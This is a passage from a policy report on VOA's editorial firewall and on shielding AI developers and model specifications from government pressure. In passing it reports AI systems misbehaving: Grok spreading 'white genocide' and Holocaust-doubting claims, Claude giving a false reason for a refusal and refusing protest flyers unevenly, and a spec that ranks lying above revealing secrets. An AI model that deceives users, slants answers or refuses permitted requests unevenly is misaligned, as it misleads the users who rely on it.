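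Several allegations concern the Persian service and Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Lake had put Ali Javanmardi, a USAGM employee, in charge of the service. The plaintiffs allege that he:

- refused to play audio of protesters in Iran shouting Pahlavi's name
- ran a service that muted its report of a protest in Norway as the crowd began to chant "Long live the Shah"
- told staff not to report a US senator's post about meeting Pahlavi
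- required his own approval for every guest, and banned guests from mentioning the Pahlavi family.

They also allege that VOA ended a journalist's contract in early March 2026, days after he complained to Javanmardi about censorship.

Lake explained the change in an interview that February, which the complaint quotes. She said VOA's earlier coverage had favoured one opposition leader, the monarchist, and that it was not American policy to choose Iran's next leader. If the coverage was lopsided, an editor could properly have corrected it. But Lake cited government policy to justify the change, and the firewall exists to keep officials from making editorial decisions on that basis.

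The plaintiffs allege that VOA's Mandarin service became a mouthpiece for the White House. In January 2026 Lake appointed Hui Jing to run it. Jing, a former VOA contractor who had worked for the Epoch Times newspaper, allegedly told staff they would keep their jobs if they were loyal to the administration. That month the service published an article crediting Trump's "dealmaking ability" with halting or restraining eight conflicts. The same phrase had appeared in several White House statements. The article carried an AI-generated picture of Trump in front of the American flag and a world map.

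VOA's central newsroom allegedly produced little more than rewritten press releases. The plaintiffs cite an article on the war with Iran that quoted only Trump, his officials and an Israeli military official. They allege that VOA barely mentioned the deadly bombing of an Iranian girls' school on 28 February 2026 and omitted the death tolls from American strikes.

The evidence for these claims varies. The articles and Lake's interview are public, so anyone can compare them with the charter. Many of the claims about orders to staff are made "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe them but may not know them first-hand. Newhouse ran the central newsroom only until December 2025, and Tanzeem had been on leave since March of that year. The court would need testimony from people who worked in the Persian and Mandarin services to establish who gave which instruction.

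The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs filed their opposition on 31 July 2026, and #SaveVOA's timeline lists no decision on the request between then and mid-October.

### The ruling on Michael Abramowitz

On 10 November 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an injunction that bars USAGM from removing Abramowitz without the advisory board's approval. Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026), by the law professor Jonathan Adler, explains the court's reasoning.

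The government argued that the law unconstitutionally restricts the president's power to dismiss officials. The Supreme Court had recently affirmed in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president can generally remove the principal officers who lead federal agencies. But VOA's director is an inferior officer, meaning one who answers to a superior below the president. The three judges held that Congress could give the advisory board the power to remove the director, because the president has adequate control of the board and so keeps indirect control of the director.

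The judges also rejected the argument that Abramowitz should have taken his case to the board that hears federal employees' disputes. They called his protection "a durable barrier against any breach of the firewall", which a court could enforce directly.

Adler objects that the president has control only in theory. Because six of the seven seats are empty, the board has no quorum and cannot remove anyone. If the Senate refused to confirm new members, Abramowitz could stay indefinitely. But Trump created those vacancies himself and can nominate people to fill them. Adler expected the administration to appeal again, eventually to the Supreme Court.

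The ruling did not immediately return Abramowitz to his office. In a statement quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump Admin Illegally Fired Head* (2026), he said the government no longer had any reason to keep him from doing his job.

The agency may soon have a confirmed chief executive. In early December, a Senate committee voted along party lines to advance Sarah Rogers's nomination, according to a Jewish Insider headline carried by NewsNow's *Voice of America News*. Rogers was the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy when Trump nominated her in March. At her hearing in July, she indicated she was open to restoring more language services but gave few details.

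### The parts a working firewall needs

VOA's experience suggests that a firewall needs at least six parts. American law supplied some of them much better than others.

| Part | What American law provided | How it fared in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of appointments | A board must approve VOA's director | Lake ran the agency unlawfully for months and chose the heads of language services |
| Protection from removal | A board majority must agree | Courts upheld it, but the director was still out of his office after the ruling |
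| A ban on instructions | A duty to "respect" independence | Journalists allege repeated breaches, and the case is pending |
| Secure funding | Money that Congress votes each year | Congress voted the money, but the agency cut most services |
| Someone who can sue | General rights to go to court | Staff and the director won rulings, while the audience's rights remain uncertain |
| Speed | No automatic pause on disputed changes | Officials acted within days, and final rulings took a year or more |

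The rules on appointments protect too few people. The board has to approve VOA's director, but the statute doesn't mention the people who run the language services. If the allegations are true, officials controlled Persian coverage by putting a USAGM employee in charge of it. A stronger firewall would also cover senior editors and prevent the overseeing agency from assigning its own staff to edit the news.

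A president can also empty the board by dismissing its members. He cannot empty it by declining to nominate anyone, because members stay on after their terms expire until the Senate confirms a successor. The lack of a working board has protected Abramowitz's title, since nobody can lawfully approve his removal, but it also leaves VOA's journalists without a board to defend them. Firm protection from dismissal might not survive in court, because the November ruling relied on the president's control over board members.

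The American firewall clause uses the word "respect", which is a weak way to ban instructions. BBC board members may not seek or take instructions, and British ministers who use their power over broadcasts must do so in writing. The American clause has neither rule, so a journalist has to prove that a conversation or an assignment amounted to interference. The clause also treats the secretary of state and the agency's chief executive as separate people. In March 2026 the acting chief executive, Michael Rigas, was also a deputy secretary of state, so the official in charge of the broadcasters worked for the department that the firewall is meant to keep at a distance.

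Congress provided $653 million for the 2026 financial year, but this did not guarantee broadcasts in any particular language, such as Korean, because the agency decides how to divide the money. In September 2026 Lamberth was still trying to find out how much of it the agency had spent. According to #SaveVOA, the agency's plan for the year contains no reason for the reduced number of languages. Congress could set a minimum service in law, though this would make it harder to drop a language that few people still needed.

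Lawsuits succeeded mainly because VOA's employees had something concrete to lose. Abramowitz could challenge his own dismissal, and staff could challenge the cuts that kept them from working. But in May 2025 the appeals panel doubted that a court could order staff across the whole agency back to work. Listeners have a weaker position. In *Newhouse*, PEN America and Reporters Without Borders argue that their members have a constitutional right to receive VOA's news because many of them rely on it for their work. If the court accepts this, some of VOA's audience will be able to enforce the firewall, though an ordinary listener in Tehran would probably struggle to show a close enough connection.

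The administration's greatest advantage was speed. The State Department's inspector general found that the agency had carried out most of its reductions within one day, which he called "unprecedented" in the federal government. The final ruling against the reductions came a year later, and the government could still appeal. In 2020, by contrast, the court issued its injunction about six weeks after the officials sued. A rule that automatically paused large cuts until the board or a court had reviewed them would remove much of the advantage of acting first, but it would also delay lawful, sensible reforms.

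### What a court order can't restore

Courts can undo a written decision. They voided the layoffs and upheld Abramowitz's claim to his job. They can also order the agency to explain its spending and recall its staff. Even these remedies have been slow. The Washington Post estimated in October 2026 that the government was paying $1.6 million a week to keep 420 VOA staff on leave, according to a post quoted in lamplighter's *Trump Tried to Dismantle Voice of America* (2026) on the discussion site Drudge Retort.

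VOA's main English website resumed on 5 October after a break of almost 19 months, carrying translated stories from the remaining language services, but VOA had not resumed broadcasting in English. On 13 October, the government argued that parts of the staff's and Abramowitz's cases were moot because the agency had changed its policies since the shutdown.

An audience is harder to recover. Some former listeners have probably found other sources and may not come back, and others may return but trust VOA less. USAGM's networks together reached 427 million people in September 2024, according to the *Newhouse* plaintiffs. The Mandarin service alone had 33 million a week that July, when it was broadcasting more than 70 hours of television. The plaintiffs allege that its audience is now much smaller but give no current figure, so the loss is hard to measure.

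Some experienced journalists may not return either. Ksenia Turkova, one of the plaintiffs, had worked for the Russian service since 2017. When the agency offered her work again in September 2025, she declined because she expected censorship.

The missing reports would also have been most useful while events were happening. If the allegations are true, Persian-speaking listeners went without independent coverage of the opposition and the war while Iran's government repeatedly cut off the internet. The plaintiffs are asking for an injunction, a declaration that officials broke the law, and nominal damages. Winning all of this would protect only future coverage.

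## A firewall between a government and an AI developer

Voice of America's firewall protects journalists whom the government itself employs. Most AI developers are private companies, so officials can't appoint the people who shape a model's answers. But they can grant or withhold contracts, licences and endorsements, and a firewall around a developer would mainly have to limit how they use those powers. Each part of a broadcaster's firewall has a rough counterpart:

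| At a broadcaster | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| An editor-in-chief has the final say on the news | Staff write the model's specification, train the model to follow it, write its system prompt and approve each release |
| Officials may not give instructions about coverage | Officials may not ask for changes to what the model tells users about politics |
| Officials can't easily dismiss the director | Officials may not cancel contracts, refuse licences or end support because they dislike the model's answers |
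| The director and staff can sue | The company can sue, and perhaps its staff |

The specification, which some developers call a constitution, states how a developer's model should behave. It is the closest thing the developer has to an editorial policy. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, published by both Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI, McMullan and Frazier (2026) expect politicians to take an interest in the specification. Changing it affects all the training that depends on it. A legislator's aide could mark it up without technical help, and a politician could show voters the result.

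Defining an instruction is harder. Officials have good reasons to contact a developer, for example if its model gives voters the wrong polling date or helps people make weapons. A workable rule might let officials report errors and supply evidence, as any user can, and require security measures under a published law. It would forbid requests, offers and threats about how the model describes a government, its policies or its opponents. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a request to block "terrorist propaganda" that turns out to include an opposition newspaper. The rule should also bind the company, as the BBC's charter binds its board, so that executives couldn't ask officials what they would like the model to say.

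Officials can't dismiss a private company's staff, though a broadcaster's rules on dismissal would work almost unchanged for the state-owned institute behind Falcon. A private company can sue over a lost contract, but it may prefer to give way if it needs a licence next year. Users would struggle to sue at all. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users could not sue officials for allegedly pressing platforms to remove posts, because the users had not shown that the pressure caused the removals. Someone who suspects that an official influenced a chatbot's answer would have even less evidence.

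### Buying power and "ideological neutrality"

The US government's most explicit rules on what models say apply to the models it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, the same day as the order that created the export programme. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

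Much of this would also suit a foreign user who wants honest answers. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specification or evaluations, so the order allows some value judgements if they are made openly. But it names only one side's ideas as dogma. Its definition of DEI covers suppressing facts about race or sex, and also incorporating "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study both concepts, and officials could disagree about whether a model that summarises their research is being accurate or ideological.

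That December, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, gave agencies guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, materials for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask about post-training, system prompts, filters and tests for political bias, in some cases across several languages. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end its contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it, and it doesn't bind national security systems.

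One of the optional questions is whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". This is sensible, and a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia has the same reason to ask an American company whether it changed its model to comply with U.S. government rules.

Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that enforcement is uneven. Vendors largely evaluate themselves, and users' complaints go to the vendor rather than the government. Hickok's organisation and others warned the budget office that xAI's Grok broke the neutrality rule, citing its claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and statements that appeared to question the Holocaust's death toll. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok campaigns on this issue, and officials may have had other reasons to keep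 Grok. Still, when officials apply a vague standard selectively, vendors have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

A standard contract clause could reduce that risk. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares two drafts from the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. The June draft keeps the duty to follow the two principles. Unlike the March draft, it requires officials to notify the vendor of a violation in writing, explain the basis and allow time to correct it before they end the contract and charge the vendor.

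The order covers only what agencies buy, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. A developer can build a separate version for federal customers. But if it trains one model for everyone, an agency's idea of neutrality will also shape the answers that users in Nairobi get.

### Discretion over export support

The export programme states no conditions on how a model answers, but its officials have a lot of discretion. The International Trade Administration has no fixed scoring formula and can weigh each consideration differently from one proposal to the next. Even a designated consortium gets each benefit only if officials judge that granting it is in the US interest.

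An applicant might therefore tone down its model's criticism of American policy without anyone asking it to. A company that lost support over its model's answers would also struggle to prove that this was the reason, because officials could point to any of several other considerations.

### The order to cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that put its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreigners inside it. This included the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

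An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when that failed. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders could not judge which side was right.

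Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the likely legal basis. The law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that lawyers had reason to question whether these laws cover merely using a model.

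Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the right to reimpose them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, apparently without a formal order.

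These measures determined who could use the models. None of the reported terms concerned the models' answers about American policy. A government can have a good reason to keep its rivals from using a model that finds security flaws, regardless of the model's answers about politics.

Officials who control access can still use that power to control content. The June letter was private, singled out one company and took effect within hours. An official could use the same procedure to punish a company for its model's answers and cite security as the reason. Even if no official ever does this, developers now know that such a letter can follow when they turn down an informal request.

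### Foreign buyers' trust

Foreign politicians reacted quickly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on certain models, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is never a good idea to have one option". Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch".

In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argued that the order undermined the government's own export plan. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreign customers to look for other suppliers. He saw this happening again, and counted 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own.

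The order can't explain most of that spending, since he published the count less than three weeks later. The EU had also launched its plan to depend less on foreign technology before the letter went out. Businesses were less keen to switch than politicians. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European companies resisted pressure to buy local because they expected it to be inefficient. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed and finds that American and European security specialists still trusted each other. The order gave foreign governments a new argument against American AI, but there is little evidence so far that it changed what their companies buy.

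Those complaints were about losing access, and nobody accused Anthropic's models of lying for the US government. But a buyer who has seen officials switch off a model overnight may wonder what else they could make its developer do.

### What it can cost to refuse an official

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's contract terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to remove those limits. On 27 February 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

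Anthropic challenged the label in two courts under different statutes, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising the administration. MeriTalk quotes her finding that the officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

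On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

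The statute at issue covers attempts to sabotage or "manipulate" a system in order to disrupt or deny its operation. The majority held that a company's actions can meet this definition without bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from the technology industry association CCIA, warns that officials could now treat openly stated licence terms as a security threat.

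The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about slanted answers. But if the majority's reading stands, officials might be able to apply it to a model that refuses to write deceptive propaganda for a military information campaign. In *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had requested the rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in November that the court would probably grant it.

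### China's open commands

China's content rules are law, so a Chinese developer that refused to protect the "national image" would be acting illegally. A firewall between officials and the developer is impossible unless the law changes. An American developer can refuse a government demand and go to court, though that may be slow and expensive.

China's written rules are public, but informal government pressure on an American company might leave no public trace. A firewall in either country would therefore have to cover private requests as well as published rules.

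### What the First Amendment protects

American developers' best existing protection is the First Amendment rule that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it and had offered one of them leniency over unrelated violations in return. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may still criticise speech and try to persuade companies to act against it.

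By the same reasoning, an official probably could not legally threaten a developer's export licence to stop its model from criticising a war. But *Vullo* would not help if the developer agreed willingly, or if it gave in and kept quiet. The rule protects speech, and it is legally unsettled how much of an AI model's output counts as speech. McMullan and Frazier note that several scholars regard a model's answers as protected, while Peter Salib argues that they aren't, because nobody is communicating when a model produces text.

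McMullan and Frazier think a model's specification has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than the model's answers, because identifiable people write it and the company publishes it as a statement of its values. They imagine a law requiring every specification to forbid "wokeness". Courts usually strike down laws that single out speech for its content. In 1974, the Supreme Court also held that Florida could not force newspapers to print politicians' replies.

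The government could respond that a specification is a working part of the product, like computer code, which courts protect less strictly. It could also call the document advertising or claim that national security justifies the rule. McMullan and Frazier expect the code argument to fail for provisions that express a company's values, such as when a model may lie, but to be stronger for practical ones, such as how carefully a model gives medical advice.

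The code argument may be stronger than they allow. Developers say their specifications shape how models behave, and the more effectively a specification does this, the more it resembles a control mechanism. A company that keeps its political guidelines in unpublished notes to the people who rate answers may also have a weaker claim, since much of that claim depends on the specification being a public statement. No court has settled the question.

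The government has more freedom as a buyer. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed it to fund family planning projects on the condition that those projects not counsel patients about abortion. McMullan and Frazier conclude that the government may likewise refuse to buy models whose specifications don't meet its requirements, which is the legal theory behind Executive Order 14319. But in 2013 the Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule governed what they said outside the funded work.

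Export support is harder to classify. The government isn't buying the model for its own use, but the exported model is part of the programme it supports. A court might therefore let the government set conditions on that model's answers, but not conditions that also covered the company's other products. If so, the Constitution would not reliably keep propaganda out of the packages that officials promote abroad, and Congress would have to ban it by statute.

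### Three possible rules

The first rule would bar officials from attaching content conditions to export support. They could still choose target countries, require security measures and exclude foreign adversaries, but could not reward or penalise a model for its position on a political question. The rule is extrapolated from broadcasting law, under which the British government agrees the World Service's objectives and languages but leaves the news to editors. It would require little change to the American programme, whose published criteria currently contain no such conditions. For the rule to be enforceable, officials would have to give written reasons for each decision, and rejected applicants would need a right of appeal.

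The second is a public log in which a developer would list each request from any government to change what the developer's model says, the office that made the request, and the company's response. Officials would have to record the same requests, so that neither side could hide one alone. This also draws on broadcasting. British ministers must put their orders to the BBC in writing, and Germany's government comments publicly on Deutsche Welle's plans.

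The technology industry has a precedent too. Kerry recalls that after Snowden's leaks, companies published reports showing they had received only a modest number of intelligence requests. He wants basic transparency requirements in AI law, though he does not propose a log of government requests about a model's answers. McMullan and Frazier think the government can probably require companies to disclose plain facts, which should cover a log. But they cite a 2023 ruling that upheld limits on what Twitter could reveal about government requests for information about its users. Officials would surely claim the same secrecy for some requests to AI developers. The log could list those after a delay, or at least count them.

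Under the third rule, a body at arm's length from ministers would decide which companies get support and hear complaints about official pressure. The precedents are Deutsche Welle's Broadcasting Board and the board that must approve the removal of VOA's director. In related proposals on safety decisions, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, and Kerry asks Congress to create a structure for reviewing the most advanced models. Neither proposal covers political content, so applying the rule there is again an extrapolation from broadcasting.

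Officials could empty such a body, as happened to VOA's advisory board. To remove the incentive, a law could keep existing support in place whenever the body lacks a quorum. It could also suspend disputed penalties until the body rules, with a short exception for emergencies. Even so, the president can generally dismiss the heads of federal agencies, so an American body with real power over exports might not stay independent for long. The log is probably the most useful of the three rules, because it would still work if officials were hostile to it, as long as companies had their own duty to publish.

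### Companies' own biases and voters' claims

Critics of a firewall can point out that companies have their own biases. Barring officials from influencing Grok would not have stopped it from raising "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. A firewall would also give a private developer the independence of a public broadcaster without the broadcaster's legal duty to be accurate.

A firewall can't stop a developer from slanting its own models. But governments can require a developer to publish its specification and let outsiders test its models as a condition of support. This would expose the company's slant without letting officials choose a different one. A company's bias is also easier to escape than a government's, since customers can move to a competitor, while a government can pressure every developer in the country at once.

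Defenders of political control argue that taxpayers fund the support, so the officials they elect should set its terms. Broadcasting law largely lets officials do this for budgets, audiences and purposes. Governments may also decide what they want from a model they buy for their own staff. Voters gain much less from a say in what an assistant tells someone in Jakarta, who can't vote those officials out and may not know they are involved. A government that wants to reach that person can publish its case under its own name, as the US government does in VOA editorials, and a model can then quote it and name the source.

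## Published model specifications

A firewall restrains officials, but users abroad also need to know what the developer has decided about how the model should behave. Some developers publish this in a model specification, or spec. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since May 2024. Anthropic calls its document Claude's constitution and released a much longer version in January 2026.

### From document to behaviour

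Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Staff from research, safety, legal, global affairs and other departments give input on the text, and dozens of people have written parts of it. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for human readers, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, which also generates training examples from it.

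*Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, describes how developers usually train a model to follow its specification. People and AI systems turn the specification into thousands of questions with good and bad answers, which the developer uses in post-training, often for weeks or months. OpenAI uses different methods for different behaviours and does not publish every detail of its training.

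A single answer that breaks the spec is weak evidence of bad faith, because a model can depart from its spec without anyone intending it. Training may lag behind a new version, teach unintended behaviour, or miss situations that come up only in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI tries to write its spec up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour, and in October 2026 it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the latest version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

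OpenAI posts each version of its Model Spec on a public website but no longer writes a blog post about every change, as *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains. An August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false premises, which are common in loaded political questions, got only a short entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The October rewrite was larger, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new text as built around five values, including honesty and transparency.

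Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec in his AI newsletter five days after the rewrite. He found them similar in philosophy and practice, but noticed that OpenAI had removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, a change it described as retiring style guidance. OpenAI had also moved a rule about the side effects of a model's actions from a level that nobody can override to one that users can. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have missed these changes.

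### Whose instructions come first

A model often receives conflicting instructions, so a spec has to rank them. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has five levels, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 rewrite left the ranking fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI uses the word "developer" for what this report calls a deployer, a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models.

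| Level | Who can change or override the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI, by changing the spec or its detailed policies | The model pursues no goals beyond those its instructions entail |
| System | OpenAI, including through messages to the model | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The deployer | A recipe app's assistant discusses only food |
| User | The deployer or the user, by explicit instruction | The model is honest and objective |
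| Guideline | The deployer or the user, even by implication | The model doesn't avoid a topic because it is sensitive |

In OpenAI's specification, the rules on honesty and objectivity rank near the bottom in authority, so a deployer can override them. In one of its examples, a deployer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model is supposed to do so without telling the user why. By the same logic, a foreign ministry could build a public chatbot on an OpenAI model and have it argue the ministry's side of a border dispute.

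OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, and the company can act against the accounts of deployers who violate them. OpenAI gives deployers this freedom partly because it expects overly restrictive deployers to lose customers in an open market. Competition may work for shopping assistants, but a citizen whose government chose the chatbot can't easily switch to another.

OpenAI makes stronger promises for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It will not intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity, and it commits to being more open when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example because of local law. When OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country, the changes may not override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government with strict content laws would use this exception, so the promise of openness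 matters most when it applies.

OpenAI encourages deployers to follow the same principles but doesn't require it. This matters for exports because a consortium in the American programme may sell a foreign government an application that a deployer has built on someone else's model. The application's users would not have the protections that OpenAI promises to ChatGPT's users.

Anthropic also ranks itself first, then deployers, then users. Its constitution lets a deployer restrict the topics Claude discusses and give it another name and personality, but not turn it against users' basic interests.

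### Honesty, politics and power in two documents

OpenAI's 2025 text defines lying to include both false statements and withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth", which is close to the definition of selective omission used for slant. Anthropic's constitution comes closer to an absolute rule, under which Claude should basically never deceive anyone, even with white lies or true statements selected to mislead.

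OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications differ on what a model may say when a deployer wants to hide which model it uses. In OpenAI's example, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to deflect questions about this. OpenAI approves of Fred telling a user who asks that it isn't sure. Anthropic lets Claude decline to reveal the underlying model but doesn't let it deny being Claude. A refusal is much better than a false answer for a foreign user who wants to know where an assistant came from, because the user can at least tell that there is something to find out.

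OpenAI's text also ranks what a model should do when a direct answer would reveal confidential information. The order of preference is to refuse, to omit information misleadingly, to lie and, last, to reveal the secret. OpenAI limits this ranking to instructions explicitly marked as confidential and expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use. The ranking would still be useful to a government that wanted to hide its involvement.

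OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to handle contested politics in much the same way. OpenAI's models should describe the significant views fairly, present the strongest arguments for each and avoid false neutrality where the evidence is clear. Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge or civil servant, who serves people of all opinions and generally keeps their own opinions private. Both companies let users ask for a one-sided argument.

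OpenAI tells models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This rule causes problems across borders, because almost everyone in one country may accept a territorial claim that almost everyone in another rejects. A model trained mostly on English text could treat acceptance among English speakers as acceptance in general.

In OpenAI's example of censored history, a model asked about Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 protests and massacre and mention that China censors the subject. OpenAI lists two breaches: refusing to answer, and giving a pleasant account of the square's cultural importance that leaves out 1989. The second resembles the soft propaganda that Colville and colleagues found, so readers can use the example to recognise it. But the rule is only a guideline, which a deployer can override without mentioning it.

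In OpenAI's examples on manipulation, whether a model should help depends on the target audience. It should refuse to write social media posts that stir up anti-government feeling among young British adults by playing on their economic worries. It may write persuasive material for a general audience, so a government's press office could still get help with ordinary advocacy. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude itself should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. One warning sign is influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing.

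OpenAI's red lines forbid the use of its models for persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes". Anthropic goes further in one respect by telling Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power is gained by a fair process, remains accountable and is exercised openly. This clause offers little protection against everyday propaganda, because a slanted answer about a border, for example, would rarely amount to an illegitimate grab for power. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, and the company trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it, so a government buyer should ask which kind it is getting.

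Both companies ask their models to respect differences between countries. OpenAI wants its models to describe unfamiliar institutions in their cultural context. One of its examples of a bad answer says that Afghan councils of elders "should likely be supplanted by modern courts". Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. None of these clauses requires a model to judge its own country's government by the same standard as others, although studies by Lim and Röttger and by Chupilkin found uneven treatment in American models.

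Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A well-formed character might handle unforeseen questions better, but outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows a rule. Claude's uneven refusals of requests for protest flyers would plainly break a rule on even-handedness. It is harder to judge whether a cautious refusal about Thailand shows good or bad character.

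### Who publishes a specification

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published a spec. Chan mentioned one borderline case, the rules Google DeepMind wrote for an earlier system called Sparrow. It is unclear whether these rules apply to the company's current models. According to Constantin, Microsoft later published its own rulebook, in September 2026.

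By Chan's count, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had not published a model specification. China has a public national content standard for its developers' models, but the state wrote it, and it does not record what each company decided.

A developer that publishes nothing may still have detailed rules. In August 2025 a whistleblower gave Reuters a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* recounts that Meta removed the passages only after journalists asked about them. Meta might never have approved them if it had expected the public to read them. A developer might likewise reject an instruction to soften criticism of an ally's human rights record if it expected the instruction to be made public.

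### Why publication helps

A published spec lets users compare what a company promised with what its model does. OpenAI argues that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". Someone who gets an evasive answer about Tiananmen from ChatGPT can point to the example in the spec and report a fault. Without a spec, the company could reply that the model was being tactful. A spec also helps when a model gives a false reason for refusing, as Claude did in the Oversight Board's test, because the user can check whether the company has the rule that the model cited.

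Publication also makes it harder for a developer to give in to pressure quietly. If an official persuaded a developer to soften its rule on contested history, the developer could change the published text, but someone like Mowshowitz could notice the change, though not who asked for it. Otherwise, the developer would have to leave the text alone and train the model to break the rule, and its staff would know they were working against a document the public can read.

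The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank founded by former Trump officials, wants Congress to make publication compulsory for the largest developers. Each would have to disclose:

- its training objectives and the values it intends the model to have
- its policies for answering different kinds of questions
- known limitations
- changes made after pretraining that affect the model's answers and values.

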